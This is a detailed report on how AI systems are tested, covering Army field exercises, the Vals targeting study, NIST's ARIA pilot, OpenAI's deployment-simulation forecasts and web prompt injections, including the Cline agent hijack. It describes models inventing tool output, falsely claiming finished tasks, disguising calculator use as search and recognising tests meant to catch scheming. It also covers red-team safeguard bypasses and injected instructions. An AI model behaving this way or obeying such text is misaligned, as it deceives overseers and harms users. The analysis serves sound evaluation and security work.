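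Military officials told The Wall Street Journal that sharing data had cut the time for planning missions and briefing troops by two-thirds, as Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* reports. That figure measures speed, and a plan made quickly can still be bad. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an officer at African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco, similarly says that a decision that took three minutes with AI might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. That baseline is one officer's estimate. A better test would give the same mission to two similar staffs, one with the new tools and one with the old, and have judges score the plans without knowing which tools each staff had used.

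### Success on the closing day

On 29 July, the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis calls the system "functional but not optimized". When DefenseScoop published its account of the drones on 11 August, the Army's independent evaluators were still working on their results and had nothing to share. The Army therefore decided to expand NGC2 before the evaluators had findings, or at least before the public could see any.

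Much depended on a good result. The Army had asked for nearly $4 billion for NGC2 in its next budget. In June, before the exercise, it had chosen Anduril's data layer as the system's common basis. In October it awarded the company a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence (2026), *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Later that month, the general in charge of introducing NGC2 to the next units said the timing would depend on resources (Ceder (2026), *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

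None of this proves that the Army hid bad news. Its leaders spoke openly about overheating and promised to drop equipment that didn't work as advertised. But they didn't name any such equipment, so outsiders can't check whether the exercise changed what the Army bought.

### What one exercise can't settle

The enemy at Fort Irwin was free to choose its own moves. Brigadier Karen Peek of the British Army said this made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Still, the result depends on who plays the enemy. Sky News Arabia reports that in an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026, Ukrainian drone operators put a US armoured brigade out of the simulated battle.

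The opposing force could also use some kinds of attack more freely than others. It could jam radios, but the simulation's model of "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and cyberattacks, was still incomplete. The simulation team hoped to have a fuller one by the next experiment. The accounts from DefenseScoop and the Army describe no attempt to mislead the AI with planted data. The Fort Irwin experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effects of heat and hilly terrain than about the attacks that digital red teams study.

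Ten days also allow few repetitions. One scout said that his team had not had a crash since it began using a range-extending antenna on its drone. By the 3/*n* rule, even 30 flights without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of up to about 10%. The evidence is weaker still because the same few pilots flew in one week's weather.

### Anduril's failures in 2025

Reports about Anduril in late 2025 raised the question of what a failed test means. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises several cases from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, the Anduril software that also underlies NGC2, automatically went idle after failing to follow their instructions. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an unmanned fighter jet before a test flight. The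 same month, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* adds that two Altius drones crashed in tests in November, one after falling 8,000 feet.

Anduril replied that it tests to find failures, and that the reported ones were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. The first point is right for developmental tests, because a company that never saw a prototype fail would probably be testing it too gently. The drone boats stopped when something went wrong, which may be safer than continuing, although a boat that stops in a battle is an easy target.

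The second point is harder to judge because tests differ. Suppose a company's drone fails 10 of 5,000 tests, a rate of 0.2%. If 4,900 of those tests were routine flights and all 10 failures happened in the 100 tests under new conditions, the failure rate in new conditions was 10%. A buyer who plans to use the drone somewhere new needs the 10% figure.

The defence also doesn't cover equipment that soldiers already have. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* mentions a Ghost X drone that fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025, and Reuters reported setbacks for the Ghost programme in Ukraine. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested that established companies' resentment of a newcomer was another reason for the bad press. The crashes would be just as informative even if rivals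 had supplied the stories.

### Security flaws that soldiers wouldn't notice

In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo that the early NGC2 prototype posed a very high security risk. Any authorised user could open all its applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no adequate record of what users did. A review of one outside company's application had found 25 serious flaws in its code. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot.

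An exercise could easily have missed all of this. A soldier who can open a file without permission may just find the system convenient, and an enemy can read it without giving any sign. Three months after the memo, The Washington Times (2025) described NGC2's environment as one that enemy spies can't penetrate. Successful missions can't support that claim, so testing it takes a software review followed by a red team that tries to break in.

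The US defence research agency DARPA aims to bring such red teams into operational settings through a research programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA plans to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles by combining physical attacks, such as patterns that fool a camera, with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI models themselves. It invited bids in 2025. The programme is meant to develop the tools and methods for such testing, and the armed forces don't have to put a system through it before they use it.

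A team like this could test whether an attack that fools a drone's vision model still matters when the operator is watching the video, or when jamming has made the video too poor for the operator to check.

### A simulated battlefield and a real ship

While soldiers chose the targets at Fort Irwin, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates models, tested whether commercial models would help choose targets. International Business Times UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* describes the study, published on 17 November 2026. The researchers generated nearly 200 drone's-eye views of a fictional battlefield in Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians and ambulances, and asked the models to mark potential military targets. GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses, and in 92% when the researchers described the scene as part of a video game. The same description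 raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate from 36% to 82%.

These percentages measure how often the models marked anything at all, whether a tank or an ambulance. Another part of the study tested whether a model picked the wrong target. In satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, Claude Opus 5.5 marked a primary school next to a military compound in 22 of 32 trials, and in 23 of 32 when the researchers said the picture came from a game. The game story made little difference, which suggests that the main problem was misidentification. The trials concerned only one school, so they don't give an error rate for schools in general.

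The school test was based on a real US strike in February 2026 that hit the school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* cites a Bloomberg report that flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Palantir, which makes the targeting software involved, said there was no evidence that its product was at fault. The Vals study doesn't show that any of the models it tested played a part in the strike.

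UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* notes other limits. Vals tested commercial models, not versions that companies might supply to armed forces, and didn't ask them to decide on strikes. It also considered such models too slow to guide drones in real time, and saw a more immediate risk in their use to label large amounts of combat video. Anthropic told reporters that the study tested image recognition, not performance in a real operation (NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*). Anthropic's point is fair, but it doesn't address the finding that no safety filter blocked any of the requests.

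The Vals simulation had no officers to catch mistakes, but in an operation that CNN reported in September 2026, officers caught one only just in time. According to 444, a Hungarian news site that summarised CNN's report, the US military received intelligence in the spring that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme to the Middle East. It planned to intercept the ship, and one source said aircraft were already in the air. A closer check then showed that an analyst had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

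The analyst had asked the chatbot about an intelligence report on the ship's cargo list, and it had combined public and secret information to reach its wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which may have made the error harder to spot because it now looked like any other finding. Neither a red team nor a desert exercise would necessarily have found the problem, because no attacker had planted false information and no equipment had overheated.

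This case is better evidence than a simulation that such an error can get past several people, because it happened in a real operation. But it can't show how often that happens. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and nobody outside the military knows how many AI-assisted reports were correct or how many errors went unnoticed. Planners could study this in an exercise by mixing a few false AI-written reports with true ones and recording who notices, how soon, and what the headquarters has already ordered by then.

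### How fast to put AI into use

In January 2026 the Pentagon told its offices to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. It also set up a board that can waive testing rules not required by law. Supporters argue that delay is also risky. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that moving too slowly was the greater danger to national security, and the general in charge of US Africa Command told CBS News that it would be foolish to reject AI that opponents will use.

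A detailed objection in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, accepts that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but argues that the Pentagon has cut its ability to test while speeding up the programmes that need testing. The independent office that oversees operational tests lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In 2024, Maven, the targeting system made by Palantir, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. According to the article, no later figures are public, so nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed.

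The stated goal for Maven is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If each depended on a single identification, 60% accuracy would mean 400 errors an hour, and the analysts' 84% would mean 160. One person checking every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. People may check more carefully in practice, and the software has probably improved since 2024. But a rule that somebody must approve each target means little without a test of which errors that person can catch in the time available.

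The Fort Irwin exercise supports part of the case for speed. In ten days, soldiers found faults that months of laboratory work might have missed, and some were cheap to fix. But findings about hardware stay valid longer than findings about AI models. A terminal that overheated in July will overheat again next summer unless someone changes it, whereas under the 30-day rule a unit could be using a different model within months. Evaluators would then need to repeat at least the parts of the exercise in which soldiers relied on the old model's answers.

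## The same applications tested in three ways: the NIST pilot

Most of the red-team studies and field trials described so far examined different systems, so differences in their results may come from the systems or the tests. The US standards institute NIST addressed this problem in its ARIA 0.1 pilot, which evaluated the same chatbot applications using fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

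### Harmless tasks in place of serious risks

NIST set three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet and allergies, and in Pathfinder it had to plan a trip without inventing facts.

In the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), each task stood in for a more serious risk. Spoilers represented dangerous information, such as how to obtain harmful biological materials. Meals represented worse service for some groups of people, and travel represented confident false statements. These stand-ins let NIST test how an application protects information without using anyone's private data.

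The travel task is close to the risk it represents, because an invented landmark is itself a confident falsehood. The spoiler task is much further from the risk it represents. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous biological information but have little reason to train them to withhold the end of *Friends*, so an application that gives away a plot twist may still refuse the dangerous request.

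### What the testers did

An engineer typically ran the fixed prompts from a short script. It had three prompts about *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore and eight about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, including versions for a vegetarian and for someone with a nut allergy.

Red teamers were told to break the guardrails. The pilot's guardrails covered both what an application must withhold and what it must share, so getting it to withhold harmless information also counted as a success. NIST (2025) cited driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu as an example of a successful attack on the travel task. The red teamers came from an online exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

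Field testers first chatted with an application about any topic they liked. They then used it to plan a meal or a trip, or to ask about a TV series, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. They chose their own subjects, so their results may differ from those of the scripted test because of the subject as well as the kind of test.

Both groups filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. Field testers rated the answers on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and reported whether they had received spoilers, unsuitable food suggestions or false travel information. They also estimated how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the series. This estimate comes closest to measuring what people would do with the output, but NIST left it out of the example scores.

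Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues from the three kinds of test. They first judged whether the application had violated a guardrail. Of their 1,582 annotations, 964 concern risk, while only 65 concern content quality and 62 concern the course of the conversation.

### From answers to a score

NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined them in a scoring tree. Each level of the tree summarises the one below it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tree and gives the rules for combining scores.

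The field test of the TV application shows how it works. Annotators' scores on seven items, from guardrail violations to low-value information, were 2.29, 1.67, 3.26, 4.11, 3.06, 3.28 and 7.42. Their mean is 3.58. The field testers' scores on five items were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, with a median of 5.00. The field-testing score is the mean of the two results:

$$\frac{3.58 + 5.00}{2} = 4.29$$

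If the seven-point questionnaire scale is converted evenly, the score of 5.00 corresponds to the middle rating, so the typical tester was lukewarm about how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers were. The score doesn't mean that testers found the application dangerous.

At the top of the tree, NIST takes the highest of the three test scores. If *M*, *R* and *F* are the scores for fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing, then

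$$\text{overall score} = \max(M, R, F)$$

| Example application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The published figures for all three applications fit this rule. NIST's workshop slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, also take the maximum at this level in an invented example.

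Taking the maximum prevents a good result in one test from hiding a bad one in another, but it tends to select scores that are high by chance. Suppose an application's true score is 3 in every test, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three measured scores will average about 3.85. Adding a fourth test could raise the overall score but never lower it.

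NIST warns against comparing the columns of its results, because each covers a different application and task. The table therefore doesn't show that the meal planner is the most dangerous of the three. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

### Why a different test came out highest each time

Each application got its highest score from a different test, which seems to show that each test finds risks the others miss. But for the TV application, which test scored highest depends on how NIST combined the ratings. Greenberg and colleagues list both the mean and the median for field testing, and the published numbers show that NIST used the median for testers' ratings and the mean for annotators' scores. If it had used the mean for both, field testing would have scored 3.46, and red-teaming would have scored highest at 3.55.

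The three tests also scored different things. Only five annotator items appear in all three, and they make up the whole fixed-prompt score. On those five items, red-teaming has a higher mean than field testing for all three applications: 3.04 against 2.13 for travel, 3.74 against 2.88 for TV and 3.41 against 2.84 for meals. It also has the highest mean of the three tests for two of the applications.

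The meal planner's high score with fixed prompts holds up under both checks. Annotators rated whether the application failed to work as claimed, giving it 9.00 with fixed prompts and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not reflect real use. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because annotators gave both scores.

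The wording of the script makes the other two more plausible. Several of the meal prompts read like replies in a conversation, and the last one is a question about why the ingredients don't include cheese. If the engineer sent it on its own, no application could have identified the recipe. Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the high scores come from small samples.

Another problem is that the risk score weights all items equally. In the meal planner's field test, annotators gave low-value information 7.42 and guardrail violations 2.50, so low-value information added almost three times as much to the risk score. NIST plans to explore weighting the items differently. The scores for low-value information were also nearly identical across the three applications, at 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three different products are unlikely to score so similarly, so the item may reflect the annotators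 or the scoring method more than the applications.

### Guardrails according to annotators and users

The guardrail scores are closer to a security result than the overall score, because they leave out style and satisfaction.

| Example application | Annotators, fixed prompts | Annotators, red-teaming | Annotators, field testing | Field testers' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.33 |
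| B, TV spoilers | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| C, meals | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 | 3.33 |

Annotators gave higher guardrail scores under red-teaming than in field testing for all three applications. We would expect this when people are trying to cause violations, but three applications are little evidence. If each application were equally likely to score higher under either method, all three would score higher under red-teaming one time in eight.

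The gap is smallest for the travel application. Applications can invent facts without being attacked, so ordinary users may encounter this failure nearly as often as red teamers do. The gap is much larger for the TV application, and a field test alone would have made it look better at guarding information under attack.

The field testers' ratings measure something different from the annotators' scores, although the numbers look similar for travel and meals. Testers answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", on which 3.33 corresponds to "disagree". The typical tester therefore thought the travel application had not given false information.

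The typical tester strongly disagreed that the TV application had revealed spoilers (a rating of 0.00), while annotators gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. Part of the difference may be that annotators also counted cases where the application withheld permitted information, which the questionnaire didn't ask about. Testers who hadn't seen a series may also have failed to recognise a spoiler. If the 0.00 is a median, almost half of the testers could have given a worse rating without changing it.

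Red teamers also reported less success, with scores for successful attacks of 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89, about half the annotators' guardrail scores. The two sets of scores may still be compatible, because red teamers counted individual attacks while annotators judged whole dialogues, and a dialogue with several attacks has several chances of a violation.

Annotators couldn't decide whether there was a violation in 111 of the 741 cases (15%) where they reached the guardrail question. When they did decide, they found a violation 29% of the time. NIST also lists 267 calibrated judgements, of which violations made up 18%. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* describes calibration as a step that uses annotators' feedback to help refine the process. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the drop. If it does, settling how to judge borderline cases changed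 the violation rate proportionally about as much as moving from red-teaming to field testing did for the meal planner.

### Few testers and no release to follow

The ratings behind the three examples come from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and the annotations from 196 sessions. A failure that affects one user in 100 would probably not have occurred in a field test this small. In AFCEA's *On Point*, Reva Schwartz, who led the programme, describes its conditions as "controlled but realistic". The field testers were asked to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, so some may have had no allergy and no intention of travelling. Someone with a real nut allergy would probably check a recipe more carefully.

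NIST also had no later deployment to check its results against, so the pilot can show that the tests disagree, but not which one best predicts failures among real users. To find that out, NIST would have to follow the same applications after release and have annotators judge a sample of real conversations by the same rules.

Schwartz says that ARIA isn't meant for oversight or certification, which is sensible given these limits. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. The pilot supports this, since the meal planner's 6.30 is of little use unless the reader knows it came from a short script. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

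### The October 2024 exercise

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that had run the online red-teaming with NIST, held a second exercise in person at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues explain that the organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise and divided them into two teams. Four model owners submitted systems. The teams had to find vulnerabilities and judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

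Participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards over two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a Wired investigation. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's software for making avatar videos. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

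The 139 attacks don't give a success rate, because the count leaves out failed attempts. The count also depends on how different two attacks must be to count separately, and the people who found the attacks had already proved unusually good at finding them. It does show that there were many ways past the safeguards, including one that the ARIA pilot would have missed. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in certain languages other than English, and Schwartz and colleagues had planned the pilot entirely in English.

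The organisers never published the full report. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), and several people told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they may have learned enough to fix their own products. Other developers can't check whether the same attacks work on theirs, and outsiders can't tell how many of the 139 attacks still work.

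## Forecasts and records from deployed systems

A developer that releases a model can check its forecasts against real use, which NIST could not do for its pilot because it had no later release to compare with. Before release, the developer predicts how often each kind of failure will occur, and afterwards it compares those predictions with the rates measured in real conversations. OpenAI has done this for several of its GPT-5 models. The method suits ordinary failures, which turn up in any large sample of conversations. Evidence about attacks on released products is patchier and comes mostly from searches of the web and reported incidents.

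### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step method, called deployment simulation. The team draws a random sample of users' messages to the current model and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. A language-model grader checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share that fails is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

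A replay estimates the whole sum *F* in the formula for the failure rate in use, because it takes the frequencies *p* from real conversations. This assumes that people ask the new model much the same things as they asked the old one.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It left out business accounts, users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex and developers' own applications, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

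The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test, because the team reconstructed its forecasts for earlier models afterwards. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release, then made the replay more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The main results use the April forecasts, which were registered after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

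### Direction, size and the assumption of no change

A developer first wants to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused failures before. That test covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the chosen prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was correct 8 times and the chosen prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

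Three of the six wrong predictions from the chosen prompts were about extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the chosen prompts in 7, a lead of only two cases. Still, fixed prompts can't show a change once every model passes them, whereas a replay draws fresh material from use.

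The forecasts also came fairly close to the real rates. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which means forecasting 15 failures, or about 7, where 10 occur.

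A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare kinds roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

It was hard to forecast more accurately than that assumption of no change. The table shows how often the replay came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than each alternative did.

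| Change in the real rate | Closer than no change | Closer than chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

On the statistical score that the team registered in advance, the replay did slightly worse than assuming no change. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row because large changes matter most to a developer. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on the rates that did. The last row is therefore a better guide to whether to trust a forecast.

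However, a forecast that assumes no change can never predict that a problem will get worse. The replay's best result was a prediction of this kind. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, the replay forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207.

The replay initially scored better than the chosen prompts in 8 of 9 categories, but its lead shrank after the team corrected two mistakes that had favoured it. Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, it no longer treats this comparison as confirmatory. The team published every version, which makes the study more believable.

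### The 21-fold miss

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

A forecast can fail because the replay differs technically from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let *A* be its failure rate in replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, *B* its rate in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and *C* its rate in real use. Then

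$$\frac{A}{C} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{C}$$

*A*/*B* reflects changes in the conversations, because *A* and *B* use the same model and replay software. *B*/*C* reflects how faithfully the environment was reproduced, because *B* and *C* use the same model and conversations. For GPT-5.4, changed conversations caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. The total error on calculator hacking was 21 times, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least about 8 (21/2.5).

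Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that the replay ran on different software from ChatGPT, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should have fewer errors of this size. The change in conversations had a small effect, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. A new product that could pay bills would attract new requests, and old conversations would predict them less well.

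Replaying an agent's work runs into the same difficulty as a silent trial, because something has to respond to each step the agent takes. Giving the email assistant a real inbox could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI tried using a second model to simulate the responses, drawing on about 120,000 of its own staff's coding sessions. A judge model then compared each simulated session with the real one. It classified the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only services.

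At 50% the judge would be guessing, which could also mean it was weak. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, which gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

### Rare failures and attacks

OpenAI doesn't expect the method, as tested, to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that answered a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

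Entirely new kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect, because an audit has to find them without knowing what to look for. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its audit of real conversations would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. The audit found nothing new. If that assumption holds, there is unlikely to be a new kind of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. The evidence for the assumption is thin, because although a retrospective audit did find calculator hacking in replies from GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, that is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

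Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. This could help with rare ordinary failures, but not with attacks that nobody has sent yet, because a replay reuses old messages while attackers write new ones for the new model. Red-teaming therefore remains necessary, and OpenAI presents the replay as an addition to it.

### Auditing with public conversations

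Only the developer has the private conversations, so OpenAI also tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used the public data to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

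The average hides a large gap between chat and agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) singled out the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside auditor could learn something about a chatbot from these conversations, but very little about an email assistant.

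Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a judge found any misbehaviour. The ranking almost matched that of Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that both methods covered. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. Ordinary chats may provide evidence about serious risks, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the agreement provides little such evidence.

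### How often models recognise a test

A replay uses real messages, so it should give a model few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might reward.

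| Material | Judged to be a test | Said it was in an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often the model thought about being tested without a prompt. The judge relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions, and many of its false alarms in real use came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

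The 26.8% rate for scheming tests also comes mostly from one of the 15 scenarios, about sabotaging safety evaluations. That scenario supplied more than half of the transcripts and had a rate of 44%, while the rate across the other 14 was below 2%. A developer could probably reduce the problem a good deal by rewriting its most obvious tests.

These rates change with each model. In a separate count for the forecasting study, GPT-5.2 expressed a belief that it was being tested in about 10 of every 100,000 replies in real use. GPT-5.4 did so in about 2, compared with the replay's forecast of 2.7. These counts include only the suspicions that models write down, so a model that kept its suspicions out of its reasoning would have a low count.

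### Prompt injection on the web

To find attacks, researchers have to search the places where attackers might leave instructions. Khodayari and colleagues, whose web crawl provided the earlier estimate of how often pages contain injections, also searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections and sorted them by aim, though some have more than one.

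| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Red teams concentrate on stolen data and unauthorised actions, but only 13 injections, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to steal data, and nine of those asked only for the system's own instructions. Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, and the data-theft example it published was a site owner's experiment. The red teams may still be right to concentrate on data theft, because a thief who wants somebody's email has little reason to put the attack on a public page.

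The number of injections also does not reliably indicate the number of attackers. 54 templates account for 95% of the total, and one site had 2,180 injections. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that red-team results can be inflated in the same way.

A snapshot also over-represents long-lasting injections. If taken at a random moment, it is 52 times as likely to include a notice that stays up all year as an attack page that exists for one week. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, but because of this bias, that figure may overstate the share of injections that are standing notices.

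Criminals have begun to use indirect prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found web pages with complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought templates shared across sites suggested organised tools.

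Researchers at another company, Zscaler, later documented two campaigns, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Red teams had foreseen attacks on agents that can make payments, but an automated reviewer can be a target without that ability, because the attacker only wants a favorable verdict.

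### The attack on Cline

An attack on Cline, a coding agent, is unusually well documented. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports users post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Khan showed in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack this agent through the text of a report. The attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline to millions of developers.

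Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times without an answer, according to the timeline cited in a discussion of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Khan then published on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that somebody had already used the flaw to take publishing credentials on 27 January.

The theft became visible only on 17 February, when the intruder published an altered version of Cline. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, and a corrected version followed about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version in that time (*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*).

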